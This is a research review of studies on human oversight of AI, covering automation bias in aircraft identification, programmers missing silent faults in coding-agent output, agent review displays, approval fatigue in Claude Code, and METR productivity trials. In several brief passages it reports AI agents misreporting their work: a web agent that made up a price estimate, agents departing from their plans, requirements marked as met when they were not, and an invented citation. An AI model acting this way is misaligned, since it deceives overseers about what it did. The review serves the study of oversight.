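Someone who wrongly calls an aircraft hostile and corrects the answer on the AI's advice has used the AI well, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, makes the general point that they can learn little about people's behaviour from agreement with AI unless they also know when the people and the AI were right. Horowitz and Kahn's curve combines changes after right advice with changes after wrong advice, so the people at its peak might have accepted more bad advice, more good advice or more of both.

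One of their results does separate the two. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introduced one rose with AI background, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This is better evidence than the curve that a strong background in AI helps people use advice well.

Many people could barely do the task. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, or 53 percent, when guessing would have got them 50 percent. It is sensible to change a guess when an extensively tested AI disagrees with it. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right.

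### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed the experiment for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

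They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture contained enough information to check the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for other traits) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
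| Did not change their answer after right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The headline figures, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public, understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the advice was right in about half the rounds counted. When the advice was wrong, it misled cadets about one time in twelve and the public nearly one time in five. By both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

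Kahn and colleagues describe the fourth row as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets rejected right advice as often as the public did, but the counts behind the percentages make this doubtful. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they kept their answer in 229 of about 258 such rounds, or nearly nine in ten. Given how well they had done during practice, they can't have been rejecting the advice that often. In most of these rounds they were presumably right already and agreed with the AI.

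A proper measure of aversion would count only the rounds in which a person was wrong and the AI was right, but the paper doesn't report that number. Cadets changed their answer after correct advice about as often as the public did. If cadets made fewer mistakes at first, they had fewer chances to accept a correction, so they would have accepted a larger share of the corrections they needed. The finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups has the same weakness.

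Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it sounded well tested and 4.6 percent when it did not, while the public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The overall rates in the paper's summary statistics are about twice as high for both groups, and the paper does not explain why, but cadets changed their answers less in both sets of figures. Paying attention to an adviser's testing record is a good habit for an overseer, but it could not help here because the descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right.

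### Did AI education make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as an effect of training. It also described the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot, although the advice was a one-line identification and participants did not chat with the AI. Kahn and colleagues, however, note that West Point teaches all cadets about AI and its responsible use, and think this training probably helps, but say they cannot prove it.

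Their own regression gives the training explanation little support. It predicted whether people would follow the AI in 870 of the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong. Cadets' odds of following it were about 60 percent lower. AI background did not predict whether people followed it, and its estimated effect was close to zero, slightly in the direction of more errors. If cadets did better because they knew more about AI, as measured by the score, people with higher scores should have followed wrong advice less often, but they did not.

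AI education could still have helped in ways that the score misses. West Point teaches cadets to work with AI tools and think critically about them, and a person could learn to double-check a recommendation without being able to name three types of machine learning. But the effect of that teaching can't be separated from everything else that distinguishes cadets from the public, because the researchers didn't assign some cadets to an AI course and others to a different one.

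Skill at the task is a more obvious explanation. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the young members of the public did barely better than chance. Someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly has a good reason to ignore AI advice that it is hostile.

The regression did include practice scores, which also predicted nothing, but these came from only five two-way choices and are a poor measure of skill. If everyone in the public sample had guessed, their practice scores would have had a standard deviation of 0.22, and the actual one was 0.25. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only a small part of any real difference in skill, and much of the rest would show up as an effect of being a cadet.

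Another problem is that the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become common and their mistakes well known. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person probably hadn't changed much. The first point is right about the identification itself, but the experiment tested how people respond to an adviser labelled "AI", and three years of chatbots could well have changed what that label means to a 22-year-old. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher background scores to greater exposure since 2022.

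The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were 72 percent male and the public sample 43 percent, though the regression adjusts for sex. All the cadets attended one American academy with competitive admission, while the public sample came from nine countries. Cadets also had a lower opinion of AI's accuracy. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by about 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points. The regression adjusts for general attitudes to AI, using a seven-part measure that includes this question.

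Horowitz and Kahn originally argued that the public could stand in for military personnel on this task, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ. The West Point results count against that assumption, whatever caused the difference.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that AI teaching is needed to explain the cadets' caution. Its researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested how it affected the decisions of Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the 2,015 participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came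 from human intelligence officers rather than the system, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

If military personnel are generally wary of machines when lives are at stake, cadets might resist bad advice even if no one had taught them about AI. But the two studies don't match exactly. The cadets treated AI and human advisers almost alike, and preferring human sources is different from being able to spot wrong advice.

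### Is a little knowledge the riskiest amount?

The cadets could have been a test of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, since they had much more AI background than the public. Kahn and colleagues say cadets are further along the curve, past the point where people rely on AI too much. That fits the raw averages from the earlier study but not its statistical model. The cadet study weighted the three parts of the score equally and added a science or engineering degree to the experience part. With the earlier study's weights, the average cadet scores about 0.39, close to the model's peak of 0.42, so by that measure cadets should have been among the most easily swayed.

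The cadet study's regression tests only whether errors rise or fall steadily with AI background. If errors rose and then fell as AI background increased, the two trends could cancel out. The lack of an effect is therefore evidence against the simple idea that more AI background means fewer errors, but it doesn't rule out a curved relationship.

Other research suggests that the answer depends on how researchers measure AI literacy. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of how conversational AI influences people, those who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the AI more. The paper notes that studies with objective tests have instead found that people with lower literacy tend to be more receptive to AI. It suggests that self-ratings may partly reflect confidence, which would fit the weak link other studies have found between self-rated and tested knowledge.

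This could produce a curve in a score that mixes the two. People in the middle would have plenty of exposure to AI, which makes them more willing to use its advice, but little tested knowledge to make them cautious. Only people near the top would have both. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Horowitz and Kahn found a similar curve using the quiz questions alone.

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, describe almost the reverse pattern, in which people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust and very heavy users may rely on AI too much. They review other people's research to support a proposal for teaching machine learning, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it shows that the shape of the relationship is unsettled. Horowitz and Kahn's data firmly support only the rise at the low end, where people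 with some background changed their answers more often than people with none.

### Changing an answer and judging oneself

Neither aircraft study measured what people believed about their own oversight. Horowitz and Kahn call their result a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, but they did not ask participants to estimate their scores or say how sure they were of an answer. Their measure of self-confidence is the number of practice aircraft a person identified correctly. Kahn and colleagues call the cadets "better calibrated", meaning that the cadets' trust in the AI was more appropriate, not that the cadets judged their own performance more accurately.

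A participant who gives up a correct answer on an AI's advice may overrate the AI, or may have too little confidence in their own judgment. Never changing an answer could likewise reflect either skill or stubbornness in being wrong. The researchers could have learned more by asking participants, after the last round, how many times they thought bad advice had led them to give up a correct answer, and comparing those estimates with the true number, which they already had.

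## Finding hidden faults in a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an AI coding agent's work with errors hidden in it. They also asked the programmers how confident they were in the result, which the researchers in the aircraft studies did not do. Programmers who were better at Python, the language used in the tasks, found more of the errors, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. When participants missed an error, they were usually confident that the code was right.

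### The experiment

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked its output less when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. Some realized this at the time, while others noticed only later. One started paying attention again after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

In the main experiment, each participant did six short programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote its code straight into their file. The agent's first attempt was one of three kinds:

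- correct code, which passed the automatic checks;
- code with a silent fault, which also passed the checks;
- code with a visible failure, which failed the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem.

Participants got two tasks of each kind, in two rounds of three. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They had to get the checks to pass before moving on, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions. The researchers had planted every fault, so they knew which ones each participant had missed.

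One task asked for a function that combines approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges into a total for each member. The agent's code correctly ignored cancelled charges, but it also ignored refunds, which it should have subtracted. A member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund would still owe $40. To find the fault, participants had to test a refund or read the code closely enough to see that it never subtracted one. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the fault, and testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

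Nine of the 12 people given this fault fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a fault in a room-booking task, where the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes but also merged back-to-back classes. Across all tasks, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39 percent.

### Python skill and experience with agents

Beginners in Python fixed 16.7 percent of their silent faults, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. Participants rated their own skill, but the levels described concrete abilities, such as reading and writing simple scripts. The correlation between skill and faults fixed was 0.34, only just significant (p = 0.041), and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.6. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so their percentages represent about 2 of 12 faults and 8 of 14.

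Experience with AI agents did not predict how many faults people fixed (p > 0.48). Participants who often gave agents multi-step tasks were no more thorough or successful than those who did so less often.

If experience with agents made people much better or much worse at finding faults, a study of 36 people would probably have detected the effect, but could easily have missed a smaller one. A correlation would have to be about 0.45 for a study of this size to detect it four times out of five. Fernandes and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between self-rated technical understanding of AI and overestimation, and a study of this size would miss an effect that small about four times out of five. The 36-person study also did not test whether skill mattered more than experience with agents, and the plausible ranges for the two overlap.

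A larger experiment also found no effect of tool experience, but found no effect of skill either. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. Participants recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect, about the rate expected from guessing. Neither their use of language models nor their Python expertise predicted their accuracy.

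The two tasks may call for different skills. Dissanayake's participants could run the code on inputs they made up, and a good programmer should be better at writing a test that exposes a fault. Kaufman and Murali's participants answered an online questionnaire and mostly had to reason from the text. The skill effect in the smaller study could also be partly due to chance.

Evidence on writing secure code is also mixed. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built a small web application with user accounts, either without AI or with one of two versions of Google's Gemini. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, while access to Gemini made no significant difference. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) observed 15 professional developers, some who had learned their trade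 before AI tools and others who had always used them. A developer's group did not reliably predict how well they handled security. In the coding sessions, nobody mentioned security in their first instructions to the AI, not even people who had just explained the relevant risks in an interview. Fifteen people are too few to settle the question, but the study shows that developers who know about a risk do not always check for it.

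Experience with AI tools may affect trust differently from programming experience. In surveys, *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that developers with more agent experience were more inclined to trust the agent over themselves, while *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that more experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves than in the AI.

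Using coding agents could also weaken the skill needed to check their work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with 59 computer science students, those who used a coding agent were productive but understood their code less well, which made the code harder for them to extend. The experiment covered only single sessions, so it doesn't show whether months of using agents make someone a worse programmer.

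### Confidence in faulty code

After each task, Dissanayake's participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 silent faults they failed to fix, they gave a 4 or a 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent fault and 4.12 when they had not. Confidence did not track task difficulty either. It averaged 4.50 for the refund task and 4.08 for the room-booking task, although nine people succeeded at the first and one at the second.

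A rating of 4 may have been reasonable as an average over all six tasks. Participants had to get the checks to pass, so they presumably fixed nearly all the visible failures. If they fixed all of them and left the correct code alone, about 80 percent of their solutions were right. But they were almost as confident in the solutions that still contained a silent fault. A manager who rechecked only the solutions that participants doubted would have missed most of the faults.

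Less experienced programmers caught fewer faults but were not correspondingly less confident. In the puzzle experiment by McIntosh and colleagues, by contrast, poor performers were appropriately less sure of their answers. The results may differ because everyone in the coding study could produce working code with the agent's help, so beginners had fewer signs that the task was too hard for them.

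Participants fixed 27.8 percent of the silent faults in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second, after they had seen their results. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09, and the researchers found no evidence that it had become better calibrated. The gap between confidence and performance shrank only because performance improved. In the second round, participants were nearly as confident when they missed a fault (3.94) as when they fixed one (4.22).

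The improvement may come from seeing the results, practice or suspicion. One participant who had unexpectedly failed a task said the failure suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The researchers had no comparison group that did the second round without first seeing its results, so they could not separate these explanations. They randomised which set of tasks came first, so easier tasks in the second round are an unlikely cause.

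*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) measured overconfidence more directly. In the study, 72 participants wrote a Python program with ChatGPT and predicted what share of 33 hidden tests it would pass. Those who went straight to prompting overestimated their pass rate by about 23 percentage points.

Neither self-rated Python proficiency nor self-rated familiarity with language models was significantly related to this error. The estimated increase in overconfidence was 5.6 points per unit of proficiency (plausible range −0.1 to 11.4) and 2.6 points per unit of familiarity (−3.3 to 8.5), so familiarity could still have a harmful effect or a small helpful one. The estimate for Python proficiency is a reason not to assume that skilled programmers judge themselves better just because they write or check code better.

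Preparation before prompting mattered much more. One group first had to write down what the program must always do, what it must never do and how it should handle unusual cases. Their programs failed about half as many tests, but the participants underestimated their pass rate by about 22 points. Writing out the requirements seems to have shown people how much could go wrong, but it replaced overconfidence with equally large underconfidence.

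Programmers can be overconfident in their code with or without AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant produced fully secure code on either of two tasks, but most were confident that they had, whether or not they used AI. Heavy users can also doubt their ability to check code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a survey of students, found that 70 percent had been using AI for programming at least daily, but only 36 percent believed they could assess whether generated code was correct. Their doubts may have been justified, since more than half did not believe they could write tests or debug an error without help.

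### Signs of real checking

Most of Dissanayake's participants did check the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent fault, they did something beyond running the required checks. The researchers reviewed messages, test runs and edits to find where the checking failed.

| What happened to the silent fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Participant checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
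| Participant tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the fault | 28 |

Participants most often failed by checking only in general terms, for example by asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. They checked beyond the minimum in about 92 percent of these tasks in the first round and 91 percent in the second, but the share of faults they recognised rose from 31 to 54 percent. Counting how often overseers test something would not have shown this improvement.

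Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether a participant had fixed the silent fault. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. Kaufman and Murali's participants had nothing to repair but still took longer when they correctly rejected a faulty assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds).

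Participants also spent more of their time without typing when they fixed the fault (62 percent) than when they did not (43 percent). They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. Typing speed and mouse movement did not differ between the two outcomes. Eye movements and heart and breathing measurements, recorded with glasses and a smartwatch, were not reliable signs either.

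Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked each solution. These ratings were no use for comparing people, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others, but they were somewhat informative for comparing one person's reviews. Sixteen participants fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the fault. Because they gave the ratings afterwards, finding the fault may itself have made them feel thorough. The ratings might be less informative in ordinary work, where an overseer compares one uneventful review with another.

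Similar signs appear when students use tools that suggest code as they type. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, inserted questions to test whether students were paying attention to the suggestions. Students who accepted more suggestions did worse on these questions, and those who looked at suggestions for longer did better. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, found that users typically discover errors only when they actively inspect the agent's output.

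### Alertness after a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues wanted to know how long people stay alert to an agent's mistakes after seeing it fail. When a silent fault came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The researchers suggest that a single success may be enough to restore trust, but they treat the result as tentative because the second group had only six people.

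The contrast also warrants caution because most of it comes from the very low rate in the group of six. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent faults that came before the visible failure in their round, so a visible failure raised the rate only to 50 percent at best. If participants' alertness had simply worn off, the rate in the group of six should have returned to about 39 percent instead of falling to 9.

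The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but these six people always encountered the silent fault at the end of a round, when they may have been tired. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the two groups together fixed 13 faults, while the paper's overall rate for silent faults after a visible failure implies 14. If the extra fix belongs to the group of six, they fixed 2 of 11, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

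### A faster review that caught no more errors

Long records of an agent's actions are hard to review, so a better display might help overseers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this with an agent that looks up information on the web. In a first study, 12 people used the existing display, which lists every step. One task was to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made up an estimate, and only three participants noticed.

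The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with 12 people, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study. Participants caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show a sensible plan without revealing a mistake in one of its steps.

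For the final experiment, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record and linked each item to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants judged whether the agent's answers were right, half of them with the old display and half with the new one. All 12 worked at a large technology company and had used agents before.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
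| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they caught a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display seems to have helped participants find errors faster, though with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. It did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Participants gave two more correct verdicts out of 48 with it, and the paper's averages imply that both came from accepting right answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

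Confidence rose most when participants accepted a wrong answer. With the new display, they were surer of the wrong answers they accepted than of the ones they caught. The researchers suspect that the green tick marks beside each requirement raised their confidence. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't, so participants were partly looking at the agent's own assessment of its work.

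Kaufman and Murali found a similar problem with written explanations. They showed some assertions with a comment describing what the assertion checked. Accurate comments did not significantly improve people's judgments. When a comment left out part of the assertion, people were less accurate than with an accurate comment, but more confident than with no comment.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could not compare experienced and inexperienced users of agents, because everyone in the final experiment had some experience. These participants still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

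## Experienced developers in daily work with AI tools

Records of daily work can show part of how people oversee AI after months of using it, which an experiment lasting an hour or two can't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking permission, but they also interrupted it more often. The study did not count the agent's errors, so it can't show whether experienced users caught more of them.

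Developers' beliefs about how much AI helps them are easier to check, at least when those beliefs are about speed. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them faster, but it had actually slowed them down.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Claude Code reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time of the study, it asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Users could also interrupt it while it was working. In the table, a turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

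| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

The first row could mean that people become complacent and check less after hundreds of successful sessions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people faced with one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They also point to the loss of practice that Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. Their position paper relies on other people's research, so it makes complacency plausible but doesn't show that it explains these users' behaviour.

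Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy instead. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This would be sensible, since approving every step is impractical when one instruction can lead to a hundred. Anthropic has an interest in this interpretation because it sells the product and advises against rules that would require people to approve every action.

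The pattern could also have causes other than complacency or strategy. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may have taken a while to change a default setting they disliked. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The study covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such keen users may have favoured automatic approval from the start.

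The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems, because only 32 percent of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic did not report whether these shares change with experience.

Experienced users' turns may also contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task. Each instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions, and each one from an expert led to about 12. If new and experienced users differed by as much, interrupting 5 percent of turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions for new users, and interrupting 9 percent would mean 0.75 per 100 for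 experienced users. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, so this calculation shows only that experienced users could be interrupting less often per action, even though they interrupt more often per turn.

In the same study, people who knew their subject delegated more work per instruction and still had better sessions, which is somewhat reassuring. Sessions rated intermediate or higher in expertise ended in verified success 28 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent. But verification relied on signs such as passing tests, saved work or the user's own confirmation, so a session with an unnoticed fault could count as a success. Claude also rated expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and how often they corrected it,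 so the definition of an expert already includes some good oversight.

### How well people check each step

People lose little by giving up step-by-step approval if they weren't checking the steps properly. Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because 97 percent of the commands may have been harmless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

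Anthropic also had an outside firm test people's attention directly. The firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5 percent did when it came after 50 or more requests.

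This is good evidence that people tire of approving requests, although the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. It does not show that experience makes people careless, because the decline happened within a single session. A developer who has used the agent for a year may start each day as alert as a beginner or already in the habit of clicking "yes". Anthropic did not break the results down by the testers' experience with coding agents.

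Anthropic published these figures to justify a new default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have started in a mode where software checks each action and the user sees far fewer approval requests. If researchers repeated the comparison of new and experienced users today, the new users would therefore never have got used to approving each step.

Researchers would need to know which turns contained a serious error, and whether the user stopped the agent in those turns, to tell complacency from good strategy. If users have become complacent, they should be interrupting a smaller share of the faulty turns than they did as beginners. If they have learned when to step in, they should be interrupting at least as large a share, and mainly interrupting turns that need it. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 90 of 1,000 turns, and 50 of the 1,000 contain a serious error.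 Those 90 could include 45 of the faulty turns, or only the four or five expected by chance.

Anthropic could collect such data by planting faults in the sessions of volunteers with different amounts of experience. It could also track which of the agent's changes developers later had to undo. Following the same people from their first session, on tasks of similar difficulty, would separate the effect of experience from differences between people who keep using the tool and people who quit.

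### Developers' shortcuts

It is hard to tell from usage logs how carefully developers review an agent's finished work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers began their oversight before the agent started on a task, by listing things it must never delete, working out plans with it and dividing large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately.

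The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, which fits poorly with the idea that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. However, they mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when agents worked alone for shorter stretches than they do now. The developers also noticed some problems without watching closely, for example because a run was taking unusually long. One developer reported having to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again because redirecting it midway did not work.

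The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and they used four shortcuts to do it. Several judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code, and it's useful to catch a bad plan early. But they couldn't tell from the plan where the agent had departed from it, and they knew that agents sometimes did.

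Many also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer had the agent run the tests and show the results, because results were easier to review than code. Another thought humans could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. Silent faults pass such tests, and the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues left most of those faults in the code.

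A third shortcut was to skim. Before submitting code, one developer glanced over the names and inputs of new functions and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. The developer also compared the agent's summary of its changes with its stated reasons. This comparison catches inconsistencies in the agent's account but misses errors in a consistent one.

The fourth was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Agents let people take on work outside their skills, so someone who becomes good at using agents may end up overseeing more code that they are poorly equipped to judge. If domain skill helps people find faults, as the study of hidden faults suggests, such developers could catch a smaller share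 of faults without having lost any skill.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary when there is more output than anyone can read. The developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. But the researchers interviewed only experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Beginners may use the same shortcuts or worse ones. The researchers also did not measure how many errors anyone missed.

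### METR's 2025 trial

Developers may also misjudge what they gain from AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The tools in the trial are now long out of date, and so is its estimate of their effect on speed. The trial remains valuable because the researchers measured both AI's actual effect and the effect the same developers believed it had.

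They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The trial went like this:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
3. The developer did the work, usually recording the screen, and reported the time spent, including any changes after another developer's review.
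4. At the end of the study, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result. The table applies each estimate to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

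| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the plausible range for the measured figure is 102 to 139 minutes, but even the low end is well above the developers' estimate of 80 minutes. Taking part in the study moved their estimate by only 4 minutes, and it would have had to move by 43 to match the measured result.

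A likely reason is that developers who do a task with AI never find out how long it would have taken without it. They recorded the time for every task, but 119 minutes doesn't look slow unless they know the task would otherwise have taken 100. Similarly, overseers don't find out about faults they miss if those faults have no visible effect.

The trial can't show whether experience with AI tools made these beliefs more or less accurate. Fifteen of the 16 developers had used chatbots or similar tools before, so there was almost no one to compare them with, and only seven had used Cursor. The researchers considered prior experience among 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, but that analysis concerns how fast the developers worked, not how accurately they judged their speed. The developers misjudged AI's effect despite years of experience on their own projects, and the outside experts,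 who lacked that experience, were further off.

### Later measurements and their problems

METR (2026) started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and this time found signs that AI saved time. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new recruits, the saving was 4 percent, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

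METR's study ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work by hand.

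This kind of selection hides AI's benefits. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI would halve the time on three of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 15 percent of the total time. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving is zero. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while waiting for one, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

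The trial is therefore most likely to have missed the keenest users, whose self-judgement matters most here. Their refusal to work without AI shows that they valued it highly, but the trial can't show whether they were right, because they didn't join it. METR is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments and ones with fixed tasks.

METR (2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model read the transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time the staff spent gave time-savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. The researcher who did the analysis treats this as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is much lower.

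METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some minor jobs so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an afternoon instead of several days, but the display would not have been worth making without AI.

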